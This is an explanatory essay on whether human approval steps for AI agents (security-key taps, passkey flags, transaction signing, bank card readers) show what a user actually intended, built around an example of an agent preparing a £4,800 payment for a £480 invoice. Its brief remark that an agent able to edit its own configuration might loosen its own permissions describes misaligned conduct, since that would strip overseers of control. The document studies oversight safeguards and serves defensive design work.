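# Does proving that a user is present prove that the user meant what an AI agent does?

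## Presence, identity, authorization and intent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as payments or file changes, on a user's behalf. It takes many of these actions without asking. Before others, typically those that cost money or destroy something, it stops and asks a person, who responds with a click, a typed "yes", a fingerprint or a touch on a small hardware key. Companies usually treat that response as the user's approval of the action. How much the response establishes is harder to determine. Engineers were arguing about parts of that question in the 1990s, when people were approving electronic contracts.

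Approval steps are now routine. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent runs. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a typical arrangement on a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, the agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Before they submit a workflow or write anywhere else in the user's home directory, they must show the user the action and wait for a yes or no. The designers restricted writes to the home directory because an agent that could change its own configuration without approval might loosen its own permissions.

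Consumer products went the same way. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked permission before it made a purchase or sent an email, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people, which also recalled that an earlier OpenAI agent had spent $31 of a newspaper columnist's money on a dozen eggs. (The OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now lists that product as discontinued.)

Services mostly handle these requests with their existing login tools. The best of these is the passkey, a cryptographic credential on the user's phone, computer or hardware key. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, wrote in April 2026 that every login and authentication prompt checks only whether users are who they say they are. With agents, he argued, people still direct the interaction but no longer carry it out. The FIDO Alliance (2026) set up a working group on agents that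 month, and its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* states, "There is no consistent way to verify user intent".

Vendors have been less cautious. Gliddon (2026), in *Yubico, IBM and Auth0 partner on human-in-the-loop agentic AI security*, describes a scheme in which an agent handles routine tasks itself but asks a person to approve high-risk actions with a YubiKey, a hardware login key made by Yubico. Yubico presented its July 2026 firmware as an answer to the need for "dynamic verification of human intent", and another of its announcements described the physical tap under the heading "Verifying Human Intent". Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* went furthest, claiming that a touch in response to an agent's request proves that "a human consciously authorized that specific action". Elsewhere Yubico promises only that the approver is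 physically present, that the approval belongs to a specific verified identity, and that nobody can replay the approval or manipulate it remotely. These claims are easier to defend, but they don't cover what the approver understood or wanted.

### Four claims

The word "approval" runs together four claims, and a service can have excellent evidence for one of them and none at all for another.

Presence is the claim that someone was there. The evidence for it, which engineers call user presence, is a person's physical interaction with a device at a given moment, such as a touch. Anyone who can touch the device can provide this evidence.

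Identity is the claim that the person present was the account holder. For this, services rely on user verification, a local PIN or biometric check meant to tell one user of a device from another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls authentication "necessary but insufficient" for agents as well as people. A service may identify exactly which agent sent a request and still be unable to determine whether that agent is allowed to take that action for that person.

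Authorization is permission for a particular action from someone entitled to give it. In an approval step, claiming authorization means claiming that the person agreed to what the screen displayed.

Intent is what the user wanted to happen, as distinct from what they touched, clicked or signed. To claim that a user intended something is to claim that they wanted what then happened.

The word "intent" is easy to misread in official guidelines. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, has an entry for "authentication intent", which refers to the user's intent to log in. A system can establish it by having the user press a button. NIST includes this step to stop malware on a computer from using someone's key to authenticate an attacker without that person's knowledge. A button press works well for that purpose, but it doesn't show a bank whether the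 user wanted to send money.

One can check which claims hold in a given case by comparing what the user meant, what the screen displayed, what the device signed and what the system executed. A response establishes intent only if all four match, and each match depends on a different safeguard. The match between what the user meant and what the screen displayed depends on the user's attention and understanding. A trusted display, which is a screen or window whose contents untrusted software cannot alter, ensures that the device signs what the user saw, provided that the display draws its text from the same data the device signs. Action binding ensures that the system executes what the device signed, because it makes an approval valid for one exact action and any changed detail invalidates it.

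Kodathala and colleagues find failures in much the same places: what a system shows, what the device signs and what runs afterwards. They explicitly exclude the user's judgement from their threat model, acknowledging that a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen displays accurately. The other failures can also happen without an attacker. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from a company that sells a remedy, that two genuine managers can satisfy a dual-approval rule by agreeing to what they see on a screen, even though it does not match the payment file their firm eventually transmits.

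All four things can match by luck. If an agent is right 99 times in 100, a user who approves everything unread will get the wanted result 99 times in 100, and the approval log will look good even though the user's taps did nothing to make the results right. A service that relies on a response therefore needs some reason to believe the four match, beyond the fact that they usually do.

### The plumber's invoice

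Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for £480. The agent adds a zero by mistake and prepares a payment of £4,800 to the plumber's correct account. No attacker is involved. The bank asks the user to approve the payment.

If a bare touch is enough, the bank learns only that somebody touched the device. That could be the user, or someone else who just wanted its light to stop blinking. The £4,800 leaves the account even though the touch doesn't show that anyone agreed to that amount.

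The phone compares the user's fingerprint with the one its owner enrolled. A match gives the bank decent evidence that the account holder responded, but no further information about the money.

Suppose the device now signs the payee and amount together. This is called transaction signing, which means producing a code or signature computed from the details of one transaction. European payment law requires something similar, called dynamic linking. The bank can now show that this user's key signed £4,800 and that nobody changed the figure afterwards, but it can't show which figure the user had in mind. If the agent's chat window read "Pay plumber £480?" while the device signed £4,800, the signature would still verify. If the screen correctly read £4,800 and the user tapped without looking, action binding would still work as designed, and the bank would pay the wrong amount.

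A user will catch the mistake and refuse the payment only if they read the £4,800 on the screen and remember the invoice. If they read the figure and approve it, the bank has strong evidence that they agreed to pay £4,800. They may still not have meant to pay that much, because people forget what they owe. A user who vaguely remembers a big plumbing job could read the figure correctly, approve it, and be dismayed a week later. Showing the invoice total next to the payment would help more here than a better signature.

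No system records understanding. Software can log that the screen appeared, how long it stayed up and when the user put a finger down, but someone then has to infer whether the user understood. Careful reading would not be enough by itself either. Without the signature, the bank has little to show a third party in a dispute, and without action binding, the agent could send a different payment after the user agreed to a correct one.

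### What you see is what you sign

Researchers have studied the gap between what people see on screen and what they sign. A digital signature is calculated from a string of bits using the signer's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that no bit has changed since. But people read a picture that some program draws from the bits, and the signature usually does not cover the program.

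According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the cryptography company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. The phrase means that a signature must cover exactly what the signer's screen shows. Cryptomathic adds that the user should be able to sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

The worry slightly predates the phrase. In December 1996, Bob Briscoe wrote to a web standards mailing list from a British Telecom address about what he called a security hole in signing documents that use downloadable fonts. The font arrives separately from the text, so a signature on the text alone does not guarantee what a reader will see. He wanted signatures to cover every linked resource by default. A correspondent in Graz replied that the right default depended on the application.

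Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang (1999), in *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments*, considered the case where the user cannot trust the computer at all. A smart card keeps the private key safe, but it has no trusted channel to its owner and signs whatever the attached machine sends it. Their solution lets users confirm what they have signed, but it requires a separate verification server, a substitution table and a one-time pad.

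Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, describe how a valid signature can mislead. Alice opens an electronic document, reads what it displays and signs it. Bob opens the same document, checks the signature and concludes that Alice approved what he sees. His conclusion follows only if what each of them saw means the same thing, and Kain and colleagues found that popular document formats of the time let the two displays differ while the signature stayed valid. In the same year, Jøsang and colleagues showed that font substitution could make one document display with different meanings on different computers, as Alsaid and Mitchell report in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*. One remedy Alsaid and Mitchell describe is a product that converts the document to a static image, has the user approve the image and signs that. They think it works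 well, but with larger files and much less flexibility.

The bluntest objection came in 2005. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the slogan "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits, only one of their possible representations. They replace it with a condition on both ends:

F<sub>S</sub>(doc) ≡ F<sub>V</sub>(doc)

F<sub>S</sub> is the whole process by which the signer's system turns the document's bits into something visible, F<sub>V</sub> is the same process on the verifier's side, and ≡ means that the two results have the same meaning. The condition has to hold at any later time and on any machine. The two pictures can look different, as an order and a grainy fax of it do, provided they mean the same thing.

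This version applies fairly well to agents, since the recipient is often a program. A payment message might express £480 as 48000, in pence. A screen showing "£480.00" and a bank that interprets 48000 as pence agree in meaning, though the characters differ. If the agent's software enters pounds in a field that the bank interprets as pence, the screen and the bank no longer agree on the amount, but every signature still verifies.

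Even a perfect solution would join the screen to the signature and go no further. The plumber's customer can see £4,800 and sign £4,800.

### Can anyone verify what the user wanted?

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026), a position paper accepted as a poster at a workshop on privacy and security for language models, argues that nobody can verify whether an agent's action is what the user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman consider the moment after an agent has proposed an action and before the action takes effect. A program can check then whether the action would stay under budget, touch only permitted files and call only authorized tools, and can confirm the answer afterwards by looking at the account. Intent, they write, "has no such after", because it depends on the user's state of mind, which nobody can observe. Later feedback is a poor substitute, because people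 judge a decision by how it turned out and put up with results they never asked for.

Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion through Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which implies that no general procedure can decide every non-trivial question about what programs do. Bhatia and Neuman don't rely on the theorem because it concerns well-defined properties, and they think intent isn't one. In their view, there is nothing definite to check, so they object to the word "verified". For example, they accept the cryptography in Verifiable Intent, a 2026 standard from Mastercard and Google that ties an agent's purchases to a user's authorization, but they object to its name.

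They want two results instead of one verdict: a pass or fail on the rules, and an openly uncertain score for how well the action fits the user's intent. Actions that are harder to reverse should need a higher score. They admit that nobody knows where to put the cut-off. Tuning it requires outcomes to compare with, but acceptance rates measure complacency and tolerance, which they call the calibration paradox. A cut-off that is too low lets unwanted actions through, but raising it too far produces so many prompts that people stop reading them.

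The rest of the paper is about what happens to the user when a check fails. In one example, a user's assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat, and then the letting agency's agent demands a complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor detects the overreach and halts everything. The monitor has followed its rules, but the user loses the deposit without being asked whether they would rather share the documents. A refusal can therefore miss the user's intent as badly as an approval can. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to offer the user that choice before it aborts, and to attach an undo step to each permission when it is issued. They also want companies to disregard any intent score that another firm sends without the evidence behind it. They hypothesize that easy undo steps would tempt developers to check intent carelessly, but they have not measured this.

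The distinction between the two questions seems right, but they are less separate than the paper suggests. In the plumber's case, the instruction and the invoice are both for £480, so a few lines of code that compare the payment with the invoice would reject £4,800 without having to infer what the user meant. Once a user has put part of a wish into checkable form, that part becomes a rule. Bhatia and Neuman could answer that a payment may follow the rule and still not be what the user wants, since the user might have withheld it on learning that the boiler still leaks. That is true, but much less remains uncertain than before, and the uncertainty keeps shrinking as the user specifies more. It barely shrinks for a request like "find me a nice flat", which is probably why their example is a rental.

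The claim that intent has no "after" also looks too strong in one direction, because a customer who rings the bank to say they never meant to pay £4,800 is giving good evidence of a mismatch. Silence is weak evidence that the user meant the payment, since an overcharge of £4 may go unnoticed or seem not worth a phone call. Feedback therefore catches large mismatches but misses small ones, and a developer who tunes a cut-off on complaints will tend to set it too low. Researchers can also avoid part of the calibration paradox by assigning the goal themselves. They could give volunteers a £480 invoice, have an agent propose paying £4,800, and measure how many approve it. Volunteers may take less care with pretend money than with their own, or more care because they know someone is watching.

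The central point, that a bank cannot confirm what a customer wants in the way it can confirm a balance, holds for a live transaction. The proposed score is harder to defend because of the paper's own argument. If nobody can calibrate the number, "92% match with your intent" has no clear meaning, and a user is as likely to approve it without thinking as any other prompt. Showing the plumber's customer the £480 invoice beside the £4,800 payment would be more useful.

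## Security keys and passkeys: what a touch signs

When a customer taps a security key or unlocks a passkey, the bank receives a short signed message. The WebAuthn standard determines what that message contains. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, made Level 3 of WebAuthn a Recommendation, its final stage of approval, on 25 August 2026. The first draft of Level 4, published on 15 September, keeps the Level 3 definitions of presence, verification and consent. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) uses "relying party" for the website or service that requests and checks a signature, and "authenticator" for the device or software that holds the user's private key and signs with it.

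### A login, step by step

Suppose the plumber's customer logs in to the bank. The bank's server generates a challenge, a random value at least 16 bytes long. The browser then creates a small text record, called the client data, containing the challenge, the web address that made the request (its origin), and the type of request. It computes a SHA-256 hash of this record, a 32-byte digest that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The authenticator receives the digest and the bank's domain name, but not the client data itself.

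The authenticator finds the key pair it made for that domain, and the customer sees a prompt. An authenticator with its own screen can show the prompt. Otherwise the browser does. The customer touches the device, or enters a PIN or presents a finger if the bank has asked for that. The authenticator then assembles a record of its own, the authenticator data, which normally takes up 37 bytes: 32 for a hash of the bank's domain, one for a set of yes-or-no flags and four for a counter. It signs the two parts together:

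signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The symbol ‖ means that the second item directly follows the first, so the signed message is usually 69 bytes long. The bank checks the signature with the public key it stored when the customer registered, then checks each item.

| Signed item | Where it comes from | What the bank learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Browser | The signature answers a login request, so nobody has reused one from the creation of a passkey |
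| Challenge | Bank | The response belongs to this request and is not a recording of an earlier one |
| Origin | Browser | The request came from the bank's real site, provided the browser reported it correctly |
| Domain hash | Authenticator | The authenticator used a key pair that belongs to this bank |
| User-presence flag | Authenticator | Somebody interacted with the authenticator |
| User-verification flag | Authenticator | A PIN or biometric check succeeded on the device |
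| Counter | Authenticator | A number that fails to rise may mean that someone has copied the key, though some devices leave it at zero |

This protects very well against phishing. A fake bank site has the wrong origin and the wrong domain, so the real bank will reject a signature made there.

The message has no field for an amount or a payee. The bank can record in its own database that it issued a particular challenge for a £4,800 payment, then use the challenge as a reference number to match the response to that payment. (Some designs compute the challenge from an agent's exact action, so the signature itself is tied to that action.) But the bank can't tell from the challenge whether the customer's screen showed £4,800, £480 or no figure at all.

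### Presence, verification and consent

In WebAuthn, a test of user presence yields what W3C calls "a Boolean result", meaning yes or no. The authenticator records a yes by setting one bit to 1, which doesn't show who touched the device or why.

User verification has its own bit, but W3C notes that verification doesn't give the relying party "a concrete identification of the user". If one passkey has produced two verified logins, the relying party can conclude that the same user made both. However, W3C counts everyone who shares an authenticator as one user. If a married couple have both enrolled fingerprints on the family tablet and the husband approves a payment to the plumber, the bank receives the same message it would have received from his wife.

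A bank's developers can easily miss that WebAuthn treats verification as "preferred" by default, so a login can succeed without it. A bank that needs the check has to set the option to "required" and then confirm that the verification flag is set. Developers can also easily miss that the bank must not count the flag as a second factor the first time a passkey reports it, because the bank has no reason yet to connect that PIN or fingerprint with the account holder. W3C recommends that the bank first confirm the user by another method of similar strength.

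Under the W3C standard, a user consents by agreeing with what they are being asked, and this "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". No flag records consent. The other flags in the byte show whether the user can back up the passkey, whether they have done so, and whether more data follows. W3C connects consent to the signature through what it calls an authorization gesture, a physical interaction that services often use to indicate consent. The bit is evidence of that gesture, so it is only indirect evidence of consent.

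How much the gesture reveals about consent depends on the prompt and when it appears. A person who has just clicked "log in" expects a login prompt and is unlikely to misunderstand it. If an agent triggers a payment prompt three hours after the user gave it an instruction, the flags would be identical, but the user may be in a meeting, may have forgotten the instruction, and may see only a request to confirm their identity.

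Elsewhere in the same document, W3C is less careful. It describes a login signature as the authenticator's assertion that the user consented to "a specific transaction", such as a purchase. It also lists the authenticator's prompt among the details the signature can convey, but none of the five client data fields in current use holds a prompt. The passage probably survives from Level 1, which had optional features for this purpose that W3C later removed. W3C is more accurate when it warns about authenticators that someone can invoke remotely. Even if the device checks presence, it writes, "users can be tricked into authorizing remotely initiated malicious requests".

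### When the flag is missing, and when to believe it

Every WebAuthn login requires a presence test, but creating a passkey does not always require one. If the user has already agreed to have a passkey, a website can ask for "conditional" creation, in which the browser adds the passkey without a prominent dialog. A password manager might add one this way just after its owner logs in with a saved password. The browser tells the authenticator to require neither presence nor verification, unless the process can include those checks explicitly. The website also skips its usual check of the presence bit.

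Conditional creation is a sensible trade for getting people off passwords, but it makes later signatures weaker evidence of consent. W3C describes each later signature as evidence that the person making the request is the one who consented to the passkey's creation. With conditional creation, that consent may be a setting the user accepted months earlier. A company that wants to use passkeys for approving agents' payments would do better to enrol a separate one, with a PIN or fingerprint check during enrolment.

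A bigger uncertainty is whether the flags are true. W3C allows an authenticator to be a program on an ordinary computer, a protected part of the computer's chip or a separate device, and the relying party receives data in the same format from all of them. W3C notes that if the authenticator is part of the browser, its flags may be no more trustworthy than any other data from the browser. Flags from separate high-security hardware can be much more trustworthy.

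A relying party can try to find out which kind of authenticator it is dealing with by asking for attestation when the user registers. Attestation is a signed statement about the authenticator's make and properties. In its stronger forms, the signing key belongs to the manufacturer or another authority. Without that, the relying party has no guarantee about how the authenticator operates, and even the reported model identifier could be false.

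The W3C standard defines virtual authenticators, software stand-ins for real ones, so that developers can test login pages automatically. One setting decides whether every consent gesture and presence test succeeds, and by default they all do. Another setting decides whether user verification succeeds. A developer can therefore produce a valid signature with both the user-presence and user-verification flags set when nobody is present. A test passkey opens only the accounts on which someone has registered it, so this isn't a security hole. But a bank that accepts any authenticator without attestation relies on software it knows nothing about to report that a user is present.

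This matters more with agents than with ordinary logins. If an agent runs on the same computer as a software authenticator, the bank's evidence that a person was present depends on how well the operating system keeps the two programs apart. A separate hardware key removes most of that worry because no program can press its sensor.

### YubiKey 5.8 and the bytes it is given

Yubico's pitch to companies with agents relies on that advantage. When it launched the YubiKey 5.8 firmware on 21 July 2026, Yubico (2026) said the firmware takes passkeys beyond login to "verifiable, hardware-backed authorization", with uses including AI-driven approvals. The relevant feature is previewSign, a preview of a signing extension.

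An ordinary WebAuthn signature covers the 69-byte login message, so only software that supports WebAuthn can check it. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, a YubiKey using previewSign signs its input unaltered. The result works with any system that accepts a common type of digital signature (ECDSA on the P-256 curve), including systems for PDF contracts, email and software releases.

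The process has four steps. During setup, the user touches the YubiKey once, and it generates two key pairs and releases only their public halves. Next, the relying party derives new public keys from these, as many as it likes, with no YubiKey present. In simplified form, it generates a fresh secret number τ and computes

P′ = P + τG

where P is a public key from the YubiKey and G is a fixed point on the curve that everybody uses. The relying party also produces a ticket from which only that YubiKey can recover τ. In the signing step, the user's computer sends the ticket and the data to the YubiKey. The user touches it, and the device adds τ to its own private key to get the private key that matches P′, signs the data and discards the new key. Each signature takes one touch. Finally, anyone with P′ can verify the signature. Because every P′ looks unrelated to the others, two services can't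 work out from the keys that they are dealing with the same device.

A YubiKey has no screen, so its user just sees a light and touches the sensor. A screen would not help much with this protocol, because the user's computer typically hashes the document and sends only the digest. For the plumber's payment, the YubiKey would receive 32 random-looking bytes, and nobody can work backwards from those to £4,800.

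The firmware has been shipping since July, but the extension, the feature most relevant to agents, is still a developer preview. Yubico warns on its developer page that the algorithm will change before general availability and that nobody should use the extension in production. The company has proposed it for WebAuthn Level 4, according to Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, but W3C's first Level 4 draft does not contain it.

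### Did a human consciously authorize that action?

The Tech Times claim that a touch proves "a human consciously authorized that specific action" refers to this firmware. The article, which the FIDO Alliance excerpted on its website, gives the example of a person who touches a YubiKey to approve an agent's order to change a database schema, which is how the database organises its records. It adds that the authorization happened "right now".

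The words "that specific action" are the best supported. The signature covers exact bytes, so if those bytes fully describe the change, altering one column name invalidates the signature. This is action binding as long as the database runs only the signed change. An ordinary login signature can't provide action binding by itself.

The evidence for "a human" is less direct than in a login. Yubico explains that previewSign leaves out the client data and the authenticator data. The presence and verification flags are in the authenticator data, so they are left out too. A verifier receives the document, the signature and a public key. A company that enrolled the YubiKey itself can infer a touch, because the device signs only after one. An outside auditor with only those three items couldn't distinguish the signature from one that an ordinary server program made with its own key. Yubico presents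 this compatibility with ordinary signatures as an advantage, which it is for signing contracts, but a company that wants to prove human approval also has to keep good enrolment records and be able to show them to the auditor.

A signature also doesn't always show that someone signed "right now." A login signature covers a fresh challenge, which limits how old the signature can be. A raw signature has no date, so the company has to put a challenge or a time into the document before anyone signs it.

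The signature is no evidence that the person acted "consciously". Whether the person "authorized" the change depends on what they saw and whether their employer lets them approve database changes, and the YubiKey has no information about either.

Yubico's defenders reasonably reply that the key was never supposed to do this alone. An approval program can show the whole change on an ordinary screen, compute the digest from the same text and pass it to the YubiKey. If the program is sound, the signature covers what the person saw. For example, a company could run its agent on a server and show the agent's requests on a manager's laptop that the agent can't reach. If the manager read the change and then touched the key, the company would have a decent record that the manager agreed to it.

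In that arrangement, the company relies on the laptop to show the user what the key is actually signing. The YubiKey guarantees only that nobody can copy the private key and that software can't produce a signature without a touch. The second guarantee is very useful with agents. An agent that malfunctions overnight may generate a thousand requests, but it will get no approvals until someone arrives in the morning, and then only one for each touch.

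The reply is much weaker when the agent works on the user's own computer, with access to the same browser and files as the approval program. A fault or an attack could then affect the program that draws the screen, and the YubiKey would sign whatever digest it received. The Tech Times claim could be roughly true of a carefully built system that happens to include a YubiKey, but it isn't true of the touch itself.

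### Designs that show the transaction

Engineers have long known that a security key without a screen can't show users what they are signing. Banks responded with card readers that display the payment, and makers of cryptocurrency hardware wallets put small screens on their devices. The companies behind passkeys have also tried several solutions, with less success.

The FIDO Alliance had a fairly complete design for confirming what a user approved in 2014, before WebAuthn existed. Its UAF protocol, intended mainly for phone apps, included a feature called transaction confirmation. The relying party sent a text or image describing the transaction. The authenticator displayed it, verified the user, and signed a response containing a hash of the displayed content. The response also included a value indicating that the authenticator had shown the content and the user had confirmed it, which WebAuthn's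 flags don't record. Manufacturers declared whether ordinary software, a protected part of the chip or separate hardware drew the display, so a bank could decide how far to trust it. The UAF specifications are still available, but the industry built passkeys on WebAuthn, which has no equivalent feature in Level 3.

WebAuthn originally had two optional extensions for showing the user a prompt, txAuthSimple and txAuthGeneric, both included in Level 1. According to IANA's *Web Authentication (WebAuthn)*, the official registry of the standard's identifiers, txAuthSimple lets a relying party specify a text prompt for display on a trusted device on the authenticator. txAuthGeneric used an image instead, partly so that devices unable to draw fonts could use it.

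In April 2020, Bradley (2020) merged a change titled "remove unimplemented extensions", which removed both extensions from the draft standard, and Level 2 came out a year later without them. Rusnak (2021) called this "a great shame" and posted a picture of a FIDO2 device with a display, a type of hardware he considered a "perfect match" for the extensions. Lundberg (2021) explained the decision to another participant that July. He wrote that WebAuthn extensions are optional for both browsers and authenticators, so these two needed support from browsers as well as device makers, and representatives of the major browsers had no plans to implement them.

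The browser sits between the bank and the authenticator, so an authenticator with a screen can't show the bank's text unless the browser passes it along. Displaying the text was also an optional extension, and under W3C's rules a browser or device may ignore any extension without causing an error. A bank that asked for its text to appear could therefore have received a valid login signature from a device that never displayed it, and would have had to inspect the response to find out.

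Waite (2021) insisted that removing the two extensions "was not a deprecation", since the Level 1 definitions remain valid, but conceded that the extensions "do not work in the real world". Lindemann (2023) then drafted an improved version called txAuthSimple2. Two months later, Lindemann (2024) was considering returning to the old name so that existing authenticators would work unchanged, and saw little risk of confusion because browsers had never supported the original in practice. The proposal has not been adopted into the standard. W3C's section for extensions that involve the authenticator is empty in both Level 3 and the latest drafts, although IANA still lists the original two.

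### Android's protected screen

Google went further than anyone else in protecting the display. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a feature, available on supported devices since Android 9, that uses hardware to protect the confirmation screen. An app supplies a message, which the user reads and confirms. Google designed the confirmation to be reliable even if an attacker has compromised Android or its kernel, the core of the operating system.

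The signed data contains the prompt text the user saw and any extra data from the app. Android's guidance is that relying parties should check the signature and the certificates behind the signing key, including a marker that the key can sign only after a trusted confirmation. A bank that does this has strong evidence, which a YubiKey alone can't provide, that the words "Pay £4,800 to the plumber" were on the screen when someone confirmed.

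Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* requires trusted firmware in every component involved, especially the driver for the display panel, because a bad driver could keep the user from seeing the message. The phone must also ignore any input that the user didn't generate while the dialog was active. Google's stated aim is only to give the user "a chance to read" the message. W3C's definition of consent also requires that the user read and understand.

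Few developers used Android Protected Confirmation. A change to Android's source code, *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, marked the feature as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. The change is preserved in OmniROM, a community version of Android that mirrors Google's code. Google's engineers explained that each phone maker had to maintain a lot of its own display code in the protected part of the chip, with no shared implementation, while app developers showed little interest. Developers preferred alternatives such as keys that a fingerprint unlocks, which the engineers acknowledged were "less secure than Trusted UI" but available on more phones. Those alternatives establish that the phone's owner responded, but they don't protect what the owner was looking at.

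A later change, OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid the first one and called it an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's documentation still describes the feature as available on supported phones, but a bank can't assume that its customers' phones have it. The drawbacks that prompted the first change presumably remain.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

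The design with the best prospects is Secure Payment Confirmation, another W3C project, which relies on the browser instead of a protected screen. The browser shows the payee and the amount in its own window, where the website can't draw over the text. If the customer agrees, the browser adds the payment details to the client data and asks for an ordinary passkey signature. The authenticator still receives only a hash, so it needs no screen, but the hash now covers the payee and the amount. The bank can compare both with the payment it is about to make.

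The design also relaxes WebAuthn's rule that only the bank's own site can request a signature from the bank's passkey. A shop can start the request on its own page, so the customer doesn't have to go to the bank's site and back. YubiKey 5.8 supports this by marking each passkey that permits such payments, and Yubico points out that the browser can then offer to pay with a named provider instead of showing a generic login prompt. Google shipped an early version in Chrome in 2021, and W3C made the specification a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage before final approval, in 2023. Yubico's support in 2026 suggests that companies are still investing in it.

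Secure Payment Confirmation probably lasted where the others struggled because it offers shops something besides security. A checkout that doesn't send customers elsewhere is likely to lose fewer of them. Android's protected screen, by contrast, was expensive for phone makers and gave app developers another dialog to design around.

It would be a clear improvement on a bare passkey for the plumber's payment, because the customer would see £4,800 in the browser's window and the signature would cover that figure. The protection against a compromised computer is weaker than Android's, because an attacker who controls the browser also controls the window. It also covers only payments. There is no standard browser window that shows the details when an agent wants to delete a folder or change a database, so each developer has to build one.

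## Online banking: from one-time codes to transaction signing

Banks faced this problem before most other companies, because criminals were changing their customers' payments. *Optimised to Fail* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) cites industry figures for UK losses from online banking fraud of £21.4 million in the first half of 2008, up 185% on a year earlier. Some banks had responded to stolen passwords by giving customers one-time codes, on a printed list or from a small electronic generator. These codes stopped thieves from reusing old credentials, but not malware from changing a payment while the customer was making it.

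### A genuine code for the wrong payment

A typical generator computes each code from a secret key and either the time or a counter:

code = f(key, time or counter)

The payment isn't one of the inputs, so the code works for whatever payment the bank is processing when the code arrives.

Suppose the plumber's customer has malware in the browser and enters a payment of £480. The malware sends the bank a different payee and a larger amount, but leaves "£480" and the plumber's name on the screen. The bank asks for a code, and the customer types in one from the generator. The bank checks that the code came from this customer's generator and hasn't been used before, then pays the thief. The customer was present and the bank identified them correctly, but the customer never saw the payment that the bank made.

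An agent's mistake would get through the same way. A code that the customer enters for a £480 payment is equally valid for £4,800.

The remedy is transaction signing, which makes the payment details an input to the code, much as Europe's dynamic linking rule requires. Drimer and colleagues describe the robust version as a separate device with a trusted display, a secure way to approve what the display shows, and tamper-resistant storage for the key. Such devices typically cost $100 or more at the time. British banks chose the cheaper Chip Authentication Programme (CAP), in which the customer puts an ordinary debit card into a free handheld reader. The card's chip holds the key, and the reader has a keypad and a small screen.

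### One payment through a card reader

The CAP specification was secret, so Drimer and colleagues worked out the protocol by recording the signals between cards and readers and building imitations of both. They could then generate codes that real bank websites accepted. In the version Barclays used, paying the plumber went roughly as follows.

1. The customer enters the payment on the bank's website, which requests a code from the reader.
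2. The customer puts the card in the reader, selects the "sign" function and types the card's PIN. The chip checks the PIN, and the reader stops if it is wrong.
3. The reader displays "REF:", and the customer types the plumber's account number. The customer then types the amount, £480.
4. The chip computes a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that requires a secret key, which the card shares with the bank. The MAC covers the amount, the account number, a counter that goes up with each transaction, and a record that the PIN was correct.
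5. The reader keeps 26 bits of the chip's output: one fixed bit, eight from the counter and 17 from the MAC. It displays them as an eight-digit number.
6. The customer types that number into the website. The bank repeats the calculation with the payment it received, and pays if the numbers match.

If malware has changed the payee or the amount, the bank's calculation uses different inputs and will almost certainly produce a different number. With 17 bits of the MAC in the code, the chance of an accidental match is 1 in 2<sup>17</sup>, or about 1 in 131,000.

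The reader has no connection to the computer, so malware can't alter what the customer types into it. However, Drimer and colleagues warn that Barclays customers needed to check the account number against a trustworthy source before entering it, because someone who copies it from a compromised screen signs whatever number the screen shows.

The same is true of an agent's mistake. Using the reader only catches the error if the customer takes the figure from something the agent didn't write. Suppose the agent sets up a £4,800 payment for a plumber's bill of £480. If the customer types £480 from the paper invoice, the code won't match the payment and the bank will refuse it, but if they copy £4,800 from the agent's summary, the code will be valid for the wrong amount.

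NatWest used the same kind of reader differently. Its website showed the customer an eight-digit number to type into the reader. The first four digits were random, and the last four were the end of the payee's account number. The code did not cover the amount, so in the plumber's case, where the agent had the right account, it would have been as valid for £4,800 as for £480.

### When customers can't tell what a code is for

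A CAP reader had three functions. "Identify" produced a code with no input except the PIN, "respond" used a number supplied by the bank, and "sign" used an account number and an amount. Each bank decided how to use them. Barclays required "identify" for logging in and "sign" for payments. NatWest didn't require the reader for login, but used "respond" for payments and for changes to personal details.

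Customers typed digits into the same small device and got more digits back, whatever they were using it for. To know what they were agreeing to, they had to understand what each input meant, and a prompt like "REF:" was little help. Drimer and colleagues called the instructions "complicated, unintuitive, and not made clear to customers". They thought a fake website could probably persuade people to enter a criminal's payment details while believing they were doing something else.

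The chip's calculation also failed to separate the two modes fully. It used the same input field for the bank's challenge in "respond" mode and the payee's account number in "sign" mode. If the amount was zero, the chip could not distinguish the two requests, so a code for a zero payment could also be a valid response to a bank's challenge. The immediate risk was low, because only the Barclays reader accepted a zero amount and Barclays did not use "respond". The obvious fix is to include the type of request in the calculation, as WebAuthn does.

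Barclays codes also included no new value from the bank, so the bank could not tell whether the customer had made a code a minute ago or last week. A counter only stopped anyone from using a code twice. Customers used the same card and PIN in shops, so a tampered shop terminal could produce banking codes without their knowledge.

Drimer and colleagues blamed the card readers' flaws on cost-cutting and an effort to save customers typing, but still considered the basic principle sound. Their criticism also applies beyond card readers. If a company asks for the same fingerprint to unlock an app, log in and approve an agent's payment, users may reasonably assume that the next request is for the one they do most often.

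### From typing to displaying

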